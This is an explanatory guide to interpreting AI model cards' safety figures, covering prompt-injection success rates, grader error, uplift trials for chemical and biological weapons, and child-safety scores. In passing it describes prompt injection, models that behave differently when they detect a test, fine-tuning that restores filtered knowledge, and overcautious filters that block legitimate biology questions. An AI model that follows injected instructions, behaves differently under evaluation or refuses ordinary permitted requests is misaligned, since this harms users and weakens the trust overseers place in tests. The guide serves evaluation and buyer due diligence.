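After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Haiku 5.5 had no failures in 300 harmful election requests, so its bound is 3/300, or 1%. A service that received a million such requests could have as many as 10,000 failures without contradicting the test. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 requests are too few to show it. Anthropic would need 30,000 requests without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

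The model also had no failures on the same test in Anthropic's own app, but that doesn't turn 300 trials into 600, because the requests were the same. The bound also assumes that each request is a separate draw from the requests that real users send. Anthropic modelled its requests on patterns in real use, which helps. But if a set of 300 contained only 30 different ideas, each worded in ten ways, a buyer would learn little more from it than from 30 trials, for which the bound is 3/30, or 10%.

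A single failure also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate election requests (0.33%), and the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from almost zero to about 1.8%. Haiku 4.5, the previous version, refused none, and Anthropic rightly treats the two results as equivalent.

### Fifteen attempts at a prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email telling the charity's assistant to forward a tenant's records. An attacker can usually try more than once, for example by sending another email if the first one fails.

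If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A success rate of 1% per attempt becomes 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100.

Anthropic reports Haiku 5.5's results on a prompt-injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes. An attacker had a 7.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. We can use the formula to work out the chance per attempt from these results, and then to project the chance over 100 attempts. Anthropic published only the 15-attempt figures below, and the others are calculated from the formula.

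| | Within 15 attempts | Implied chance per attempt | Projected for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, all tasks | 83.2% | 11.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Haiku 5.5, all tasks | 7.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Haiku 5.5, coding | 0.2% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Haiku 5.5, tool use | 4.0% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Haiku 5.5, operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% | 1.8% | 85% |

The new version is much harder to attack than the old one, but the overall figure of 7.1% doesn't match the risk for any of the three kinds of task. The risk is far lower when the model is used as a coding assistant, and more than three times as high when it clicks through websites.

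The projections also assume that attempts are independent, which fails when some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose that no attack ever works in nine out of ten scenarios, and each attack has a 50% chance in the tenth. The average chance per attempt is 5%, from which the formula projects a 54% chance of success within 15 attempts. The actual average is 10%, because the attacker almost always succeeds in the weak scenario and never succeeds in the other nine. The projection is therefore much too high for the nine buyers in ten whose use matches a safe scenario, and much too low for the one whose use matches the weak scenario.

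The same thing happens with the real figures. Whatever the mix of the three kinds of task behind the 7.1%, projecting each kind separately and then averaging gives between 25% and 33% for 100 attempts, compared with 39% from projecting the overall figure. Computer use probably includes some scenarios where an attack succeeds right away and others where it never does, so its 85% average is likely to be too high as well.

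A buyer can check for this because Anthropic's chart also shows success within one attempt and within ten. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, Haiku 5.5's figure for a single attempt would be about 0.5%. A much higher figure would mean the risk is concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work. The result depends on the attacker too. In a separate test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models, running 54 scenarios 200 times each. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5 when it was operating a computer, while the benchmark implies a rate nearer one in 50. The scenarios may have been easier to defend, or the attacker may have exploited weaknesses in older models that Anthropic has since fixed and missed those specific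 to the new model.

### Changes without a level

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash has a table of percentage-point changes from the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the company gives no failure rates for the new model.

| Automated test | Change from 3.7 Flash | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −0.4 | Better |
| Safety in several languages | +5.4 | Worse |
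| Safety of answers about images | 0.0 | Same |
| Tone | +0.2 | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 | Worse |

Google DeepMind writes that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly", but it doesn't give the starting level, so readers can't judge whether a 5.4-point change is slight. If Gemini 3.7 Flash broke the rules in 1% of answers, the new model does so in 6.4%, more than six times as often. If the old rate was 40%, the new one is 45.4%, a modest change in a model that was already doing badly. The charity has Polish-speaking tenants, so it would want to know the old rate and whether Polish was among the languages tested.

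Adding up the changes reported from one card to the next wouldn't give a model's absolute score. Google DeepMind says it has improved its tests, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

The table also omits the number of prompts, which readers need to tell real changes from chance. Suppose each model answered 500 prompts and failed on about 5% of them. Chance alone could then easily produce a difference of 2.7 points in either direction, so the changes of 0.4 and 1.1 points would not be evidence of a real difference. The multilingual change, which Google DeepMind calls slight, would be the only one in the table that is clearly real. This would hold even if both models failed on about 20% of prompts, which would raise the margin to about 5 points.

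When scores are close to 100%, differences can mislead in the opposite way, by making a large improvement look small. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks its models withstood rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The gain is less than four points, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of what it was. For high scores, subtracting each score from 100% and comparing the failure rates is usually clearer.

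### Tests that are hard on purpose

When nearly every model passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI retired two of its prompt-injection tests for this reason. Its main safety table now uses Production Benchmarks, which resemble difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

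To test how its models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic has a newer model continue real conversations from the middle. Users shared these conversations, and older Claude models handled some of them badly. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it difficult to change course. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, but does not measure how often a model starts badly.

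Hard test sets can also exaggerate progress. Two models might be equally safe, each failing on 5% of all prompts, but on unrelated ones. If a tester collects 100 prompts that the older model failed and runs both models on them, the older model scores 0% because the tester selected for its failures, and the newer one scores about 95%.

OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has some of this bias. Attacker programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models wrote the prompts, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is good evidence that Astra didn't just learn one attacker's patterns, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair. Astra's own refusal rate on the set is more informative than its lead over its predecessors.

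### Automated graders

A developer that tests a model on thousands of prompts can't have people read every answer, so another AI model usually grades them. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that these graders may miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. A grader may also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning.

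OpenAI corrects for length in HealthBench, a test of health advice, by taking off points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding some for shorter ones. On the professional version of the test, OpenAI reports that the adjustment lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5.4 points and Astra's by 3.5, so part of GPT-5.5's raw score came from writing more.

Grader errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The grader catches 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, which is 297 answers. The developer sees 377 flags and a measured failure rate of 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%. If staff read the flagged answers, they will find about four in five are false alarms.

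Google DeepMind manually reviewed Gemini 3.8 Flash's flagged answers and found mostly false alarms or minor lapses, which fits this pattern. The review is reassuring about the flagged answers, but it doesn't cover the harmful answers that a grader misses, like the other 20 in the example, because nobody reads those. A developer can estimate how many there are only by having people read a sample of the answers that passed.

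A test with no flagged failures is also weaker evidence of safety if the grader misses some failures. If a grader catches only 80% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 requests with none flagged rises from 1% to 1.25%. Anthropic doesn't say in its summary how it graded the election answers.

### Single questions and whole conversations

Most safety tests consist of one message and one reply. A *multi-turn* test continues the conversation, often with a second AI model playing the user and adapting to the replies. Business Standard gives Anthropic's example of a user who asks a series of questions about finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam.

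Haiku 4.5's results in long conversations show how much a single-message test can miss. Anthropic reports that the model behaved properly throughout 93% of long election conversations through the API and 87% in the app. Haiku 5.5, which had made no mistakes on the 300 single requests, scored 99% through the API and 98% in the app. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of conversations, so a reader can't tell whether the difference between 99% and 98% means anything; with 100 conversations in each setting, it would be a single conversation.

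Developers also differ in how they count failures in long conversations. Anthropic fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that follow its policies. If 99% of a model's replies are acceptable, each conversation has ten replies, and failures are independent, the model would score 99% under OpenAI's method but about 90% under Anthropic's (0.99¹⁰).

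OpenAI uses a stricter rule for its multi-turn jailbreak tests. The model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against that number. A buyer whose service is open to the public should look at the pass rate for the highest number of attempts, because a determined attacker won't stop after one.

### Comparing scores from different cards

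OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores in the Astra card with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test questions change over time. An older model's scores can also differ between cards because OpenAI may have tested a later version of it. The fairest comparison is between two columns of the same table. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI similarly recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when comparing systems.

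Scores from different developers are even harder to compare, because the test conditions can differ. On a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, Astra scored 8.5% within 15 attempts and Haiku 5.5 scored 7.1% (lower is better). But OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 without the extra protections in its products. The sets of attacks may also differ. These figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two models. Anthropic's chart, which includes other developers' models, is a better starting point for comparison, although some of those models were not tested on computer use, where Haiku 5.5 did worst.

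Few scores have a second source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results of all kinds, covering 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Almost all the results (96.5%) lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and developers reporting on their own models left out more than outsiders did.

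Even a careful comparison may not predict how often a model will misbehave in use, because some models can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings, such as a notice denying them access to a file. Contrary to what many people would expect, models that often reasoned about how a test would grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in the test. This test was a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave, but the models that did better in it still tended to do better in use.

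### Anthropic's recommendations

In a post of November 13, Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The post gives advice on designing, running and reporting such tests.

Anthropic recommends that test designers bring in subject specialists, such as psychologists or biologists, to decide what a good response looks like. It also recommends measuring both harmful help and needless refusals, testing whole conversations, and using varied questions that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Ryan adds that seemingly small choices can change a result, including whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options.

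Business Standard reports that Anthropic also distinguishes observing how a model behaves from testing what caused the behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash's multilingual result is an observation, so to find the cause, Google DeepMind would have to change one thing at a time, such as the training data, and repeat the test.

Tests can themselves be dangerous because developers run some of them with the usual safeguards off. After incidents of its own, Anthropic tightened its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, according to Ryan.

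Anthropic advises developers who can't do everything at once to prioritise three steps: decide what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Its own summary of Haiku 5.5 only partly follows this advice. Anthropic reports both over-refusal and harmful help, includes long conversations, and separates results for different kinds of task. But it describes one difference as "within the margin of error" without giving the margin.

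The charity can take the same steps on a small scale. Before trying any model, a caseworker could write 50 difficult messages from imaginary tenants and note what an acceptable reply to each would contain. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* similarly asks researchers to define a pass and a fail. The caseworker should read the replies personally, and some of the tests should be conversations of several turns. If a model passes all 50, its failure rate on messages like these could still be as high as 6%.

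## Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks

Developers of the most capable models test whether a model could help someone make a weapon that kills many people. They report the results under headings such as CBRN or CBRNE, but the tests often cover only one or two of the risks in the heading, as they did for Llama 4. The contents list of Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* shows only biological results under "CBRN evaluations".

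### Which of the five letters developers test

The table compares severe-risk assessments for four models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July.

| | Llama 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Tests described, no results | Inferred from biology tests | Expert red teaming and a trial with ten chemists | No dedicated red teaming |
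| Biological | Tests described, no results | Mainly automated tests, some by outsiders | Automated tests, red teaming and team exercises | Automated tests |
| Radiological | Named in the heading | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Nuclear | Named in the heading | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Explosive | Named in the heading | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

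*Biological* weapons get by far the most attention. An infectious agent can spread well beyond where it is released, and working with one is difficult largely because it takes knowledge and laboratory skill, which a language model might help with.

Testing for chemical weapons is less consistent. Anthropic recruited chemists to work with Mythos 5. About six weeks later, it released Opus 5 without dedicated chemical red teaming, though it kept filters for chemical weapons content. OpenAI rates biological and chemical risk as one category and uses biology tests as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The Astra card therefore contains little direct evidence about chemistry.

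The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use do not cover radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta (2025) limits its Frontier AI Framework to what it calls the most urgent risks, which are cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons are probably also left out because they require enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, so a lack of instructions is a smaller part of the obstacle. Google includes all four types of weapon in the name of its threshold, "CBRN Uplift", but its main finding for Gemini 4 Argon concerns biological information.

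*Explosives* are probably the easiest of the five for an ordinary criminal to obtain, but none of these developers has a threshold for them. The thresholds are for catastrophes, and a home-made bomb would kill far fewer people than an epidemic. To see how a model responds to questions about bombs, a buyer can look in the card's ordinary refusal tests, under a category such as violence.

### What "uplift" means

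*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other sources:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 10 out of 100 people with only a web browser can produce a workable plan for a task, and 25 out of 100 can do so with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model could contain all the information in every textbook on the subject and still provide no uplift if people can find the same textbooks in a library.

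A model's measured uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. A new model's uplift will look smaller if the group has last year's chatbot than if it has only a search engine. Five successive models could each add 5 points to what the previous one offered, and no single card would report the 25-point total. Meta reserves its top risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, so help that people can already get elsewhere counts for little. Meta also concedes that the science of evaluation is not yet good enough to measure uplift with definitive numbers.

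### Automated question sets

The cheapest tests are sets of questions that software can mark. One of the most common is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments and sometimes includes photographs. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped create it. The version OpenAI uses has 322 questions. Each comes with several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and none of the false. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra, and Anthropic reports 56% for Mythos 5.

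These scores are strong evidence that the models have expert knowledge but weaker evidence of uplift, because a person who gets good advice may still lack the equipment, materials or practice to follow it.

Refusals complicate the scores, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.33%) on another of OpenAI's tests, which covers practical laboratory knowledge and has a threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refused or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, to estimate the most that the model could know, and the score rose to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, if Astra withheld answers to the 16 questions that make up the difference. Without an adjustment, Astra would have exceeded the threshold on two of OpenAI's four tests for its lower danger level, instead of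 three.

Some developers avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5, but found that even this version sometimes considered refusing or holding back.

### Expert red teaming

In expert red teaming, specialists work with a model for hours or days on an imaginary attack and judge how useful the model was. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked them to rate uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 3 means it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offered insights that only a few people in the world could provide.

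The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it a 0, so an average of the chemists' ratings would not match any of their experiences. The disagreement may reflect the chemists' own knowledge, the scenarios they chose or their skill at using the model, and three people are too few to tell which.

The red teamers also found that the model's early plans were too optimistic and that some of its figures were guesses. People who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. This is somewhat reassuring because the people who most need the model's help are the least able to correct its errors.

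### A trial with ten chemists

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic ran one for Mythos 5 on the design of new chemical agents. Seven chemists with PhDs could use the model and three had only the internet. All ten worked alone, and outside experts graded their work on a standard scale.

Anthropic reports that uplift "clustered at moderate" and that the model provided "significant uplift" over the internet-only group. The resulting plans looked plausible, but they relied on untested assumptions and left problems of scale that the model could not solve, and nobody tried to make anything. The uplift claim is level 2 on the evidence scale because Anthropic gives no scores for either group.

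Anthropic's description of this small trial is consistent with either strong or weak evidence that the model helped, and the scores would show which it was. If the model made no difference, the chance that the three people with only the internet would finish in the bottom three places is 1 in 120, or 0.8%, because there are 120 ways to choose three of ten ranked results. A result that clear would be convincing even with ten people. But if two of the three took the last two places and the third beat four of the seven chemists who had the model, the evidence would be weak, because chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the model about 9% of the time (11 in 120).

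The choice of participants also limits what the trial can show. Anthropic calls them PhD chemists in its description of the method and "non-experts" in the results, perhaps because they were not weapons specialists. Its lower danger threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, so a trial with PhD chemists is only indirect evidence about that group.

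A biological trial for the same model had five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic does not mention a comparison group, so the reported uplift is the participants' own estimate of how much the model helped.

### A result that changed when Anthropic repeated the test

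Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise to test whether the model could substitute for rare expertise. Biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Only some of the biologists specialized in plant disease.

With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic calls the ranking the strongest single sign that the model might be approaching its higher danger threshold. But if all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The ranking is consistent with the model having closed the gap between the groups, but the same ranking would not be very surprising if specialists still had a small advantage.

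When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists scored slightly higher, reversing the earlier ranking. Graders still couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, so the main conclusion held. Neither exercise included teams without the model.

The outside commentary *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model is probably below the higher threshold. Its main criticisms are that this judgement depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no third-party check of its chemical and biological findings, although it reported such checks for some other risks.

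### What the thresholds mean

Developers use these tests to decide whether a model has reached one of the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

| Developer | Threshold | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replace the rare human experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind |
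| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people |
| Google | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Provide uplift that could lead to severe harm |

CB-1 is roughly equivalent to High, and CB-2 to Critical. CB-1 and High concern less skilled people and known weapons, while CB-2 and Critical concern experts and new weapons.

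A "high" risk level has different consequences at OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI releases models that it treats as High, with corresponding safeguards. Meta uses "high" for models that provide significant uplift, and its framework doesn't allow the release of such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate". This stricter rule makes sense for a company that publishes model weights, since it can't withdraw them later.

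### Below, not ruled out, and treated as reaching

Developers express their verdicts in three main ways, and the differences in wording matter.

A developer that places a model below a threshold is claiming that the model can't do certain things. OpenAI places Astra below Critical because it did not reach the required score on any of the four current tests for that level. In one, which involved predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 when the required score was 0.60. The claim depends on how well the required scores were chosen, and OpenAI admits that they were difficult to set. For three of the four tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

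Models rated below a threshold can be below it by very different margins. Anthropic places both Mythos 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold, but it describes Mythos 5 as near the border and says that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It rates Haiku 5.5 well below several stronger models that are also under the threshold.

When a developer says it *cannot rule out* a capability, it means its tests were not enough to exclude it. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by thezvi, Google says that without safeguards the model might be "approaching" CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological information. A buyer can't conclude from this that the model has reached that level, or that it hasn't.

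When a developer *treats* a model *as reaching* a threshold, it is announcing a decision about safeguards. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it says laboratory studies may eventually change its conclusion. According to an earlier system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI also activated the safeguards for High without "definitive evidence" that the model could give the kind of help the company was worried about. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, and applies the protections anyway.

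Developers apply these labels as a precaution, which makes them of little use for ranking models. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High, including Luna, the cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic's CB-1 models range from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.1.

### Less testing for smaller models

Anthropic placed Haiku 5.5 at CB-1 using only automated tests, without trials or expert red teaming, because the model is not among its most capable. On four automated tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, but lower than Opus 5. For the stronger Opus 5.5, Anthropic also used expert red teamers, who found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and made errors that users outside the field missed.

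The lighter testing for CB-1 matters very little to a buyer. Anthropic already assumes that Haiku 5.5 is dangerous enough to need the filters, so a trial with people could only have shown that the filters were unnecessary. The CB-2 verdict depends more on the automated scores, because Anthropic infers it from the fact that Haiku 5.5 scores below stronger models.

Automated scores can rank models in the wrong order. Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. It also gave both models a more open-ended task, with 24 hours to plan a $10,000 protein design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, where it spent hours checking its own work. These are only three runs, but they suggest that short, well-defined tasks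 don't measure something important about how models handle long projects.

Small changes to a test can also reverse a ranking. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 on the virology questions by 0.59 to 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider differences this small meaningful. It also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' security checks, because a design that scores well may not work in a laboratory.

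In the protein example, the automated tests overstated the weaker model's ability, which is an error on the side of caution. Understating a model's ability would be more worrying. A model could do poorly on short tests and still help someone who was patient and asked good questions, and only tests with people would probably reveal this.

### What the verdict means for a buyer

Tenants are much more likely to ask a housing charity's assistant about household hazards than about how to make a nerve agent. They might ask whether black mould is toxic, which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, what the symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning are, or whether the rat poison in the hallway could harm a child. These questions are legitimate, but an overcautious filter could block them because they involve chemistry or biology.

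Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, is an extreme example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. A less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions. In August 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic introduced a more precise filter that reduced these substitutions by about 85% in its own tests. Everyday health questions should now rarely trigger it. But the filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. A university laboratory would have to apply for one of Anthropic's access programmes for verified scientists or choose another model.

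The effect also depends on how the buyer uses the model. At launch, users of Anthropic's apps got an answer from the substitute model, with a notice. The API blocked the request by default, and the customer's developers had to set up a substitute. If the charity builds on an API, it should find out what a tenant would see when a filter is triggered. It could also ask each candidate model 20 ordinary questions about mould, pests, gas and cleaning products. Haiku 5.5 has the narrower filters that Anthropic designed for CB-1, without the broader restrictions on biology research, so it should cause fewer of these problems.

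A High rating shows that a model is capable and that its developer has committed to safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, describes a test in which the model answered 99% of harmless biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best systems on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

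If a model card has no section on these risks, the buyer can't assume they are low. The developer may not have tested the model, or may have tested it and not published the result. The danger is probably slight with a small, old model, which wouldn't be much help with difficult science. A missing section is a more serious gap when the model is capable and open-weight, and the buyer should then look for tests by outsiders.

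### Removing biology from the training data

Further training can undo an open-weight model's refusals, so a developer can instead try removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data. Chen and colleagues' experiment showed that this can reduce a model's score on tests of harmful knowledge. The developer also has to consider whether someone could put the knowledge back.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long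 as models with protections added after pretraining. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, which is an important gap in the method. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might be able to work out some of the missing material from general biology.

Later work on Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, was less encouraging. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, which restored some of the missing ability to make predictions about such viruses. An attacker who can get the removed data may be able to undo the filtering.

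A useful description of training-data filtering in an open-weight model's card would include the subjects removed, how much the model's harmful knowledge fell, and how much further training it took to restore that knowledge. Meta's card for Llama 4 doesn't mention removing material about weapons.

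## Child safety

Developers use "child safety" to refer to three things. The first is sexual material involving children, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether it shows a real child or is AI-generated. The second is help for adults who want to exploit a child, such as advice on grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them). The third is how a model treats users under 18. A model could refuse every sexual request about children and still encourage a 14-year-old to skip meals.

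The usage rules in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) separately list the harms they ban, which include CSAM, grooming, dangerous challenges for young users, and the promotion of unhealthy dieting to them. Model cards are often less clear, so a buyer has to work out what a statement about child safety covers.

Young users are the housing charity's most likely concern. Tenants' children may use the assistant on a parent's phone, and some 16- and 17-year-olds who have left home look for housing advice themselves.

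### What four cards cover

| | Sexual material involving children | Help for adults who would exploit a child | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Data filtering and expert tests, no results | Not separated from the other tests | No separate mention |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Passed unpublished thresholds for "child safety" | Not separated | Not separated |
| GPT-6 Astra | One category in the main safety tests | No separate score | Scores in six categories |
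| Claude Fable 5 | Part of a combined score | Part of the same score, with comments on grooming | No scores |

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish child safety scores, but they mostly measure different things. OpenAI's six scores are about teenagers using the model, while Anthropic's are about people of any age asking for something that could harm a child. Anthropic has less reason to test with young users because its own app, claude.ai, is for adults only. Businesses that serve minors with Claude must meet additional requirements in Anthropic's usage policy. A youth charity could therefore build on Claude, but the card has no score for young users.

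In April 2024, OpenAI (2024) joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and several other companies in pledging to release generative models only after evaluating them for child safety. The companies agreed to publish yearly progress updates, but the commitments OpenAI lists don't include publishing test results for each model. According to the AI Transparency Atlas, which scores model cards, child safety evaluations are among the items most often missing. If a company signed the pledge but publishes no child safety results, a buyer can ask for them, because the company promised to run the tests.

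### A pass mark that Google doesn't publish

Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety. Expert teams developed the thresholds to protect children online and to meet Google's commitments. The company doesn't publish the thresholds, the model's results or the number of tests.

This is level 2 on the evidence scale, and it adds little to what a buyer could already assume. If a model has to meet the thresholds before launch, every model that Google launches has presumably met them. The sentence leaves out the pass mark, which could be 90% or 99.9%, and how far above it the model scored. It also leaves unclear whether the thresholds cover abuse material, grooming, young users or all three.

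According to the card, specialists from outside the model's development team attacked the model by hand, which makes the result more credible than a check by the people who built it. They found performance "similar or improved" compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash on Google's content policies in general, including child safety. That is hard to reconcile with the new model's worse result on the automated multilingual test. The specialists may have worked mainly in English, or the worse automated result may have had nothing to do with child safety. The charity should ask Google which languages the child safety tests covered.

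### Scores for users under 18

OpenAI tests how well its models follow stricter rules for teenagers in six categories. The test cases are deliberately difficult, as in its main safety table. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

OpenAI first published these tests in *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card for two updated models in ChatGPT. The scores below are from that card. A score of 1 would mean the model met OpenAI's standards for teenagers every time.

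| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Astra improved most in the two categories where GPT-5.6 Sol did worst in August. Sol failed nearly one in five of the eating disorder cases that month, a weakness that an average of the six scores would have hidden. A school or a sports club may want to look at the eating disorder row first.

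OpenAI's comments on the table are confusing. The company mentions gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content, then says it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. But the score for eating disorders rose by 17 points, which would be significant on a standard test with more than about 50 prompts per model. Either OpenAI used no more than about 50 prompts in this category, or it didn't mean its statement about significance to apply to every row. If it used that few, the margin of error on Sol's score of 0.808 would be at least 11 points in either direction.

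The same card shows how much a score depends on the type of test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm when tested under the rules for teenagers. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI didn't design specifically for teenagers, 90.1% of its replies were acceptable. The higher figure isn't reliable evidence for a buyer whose young users might talk to the assistant for an hour.

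OpenAI measured Astra's scores for teenagers with its protections for under-18s in place. It trained Astra to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. ChatGPT also limits some sensitive content, suggests breaks and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 in August, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

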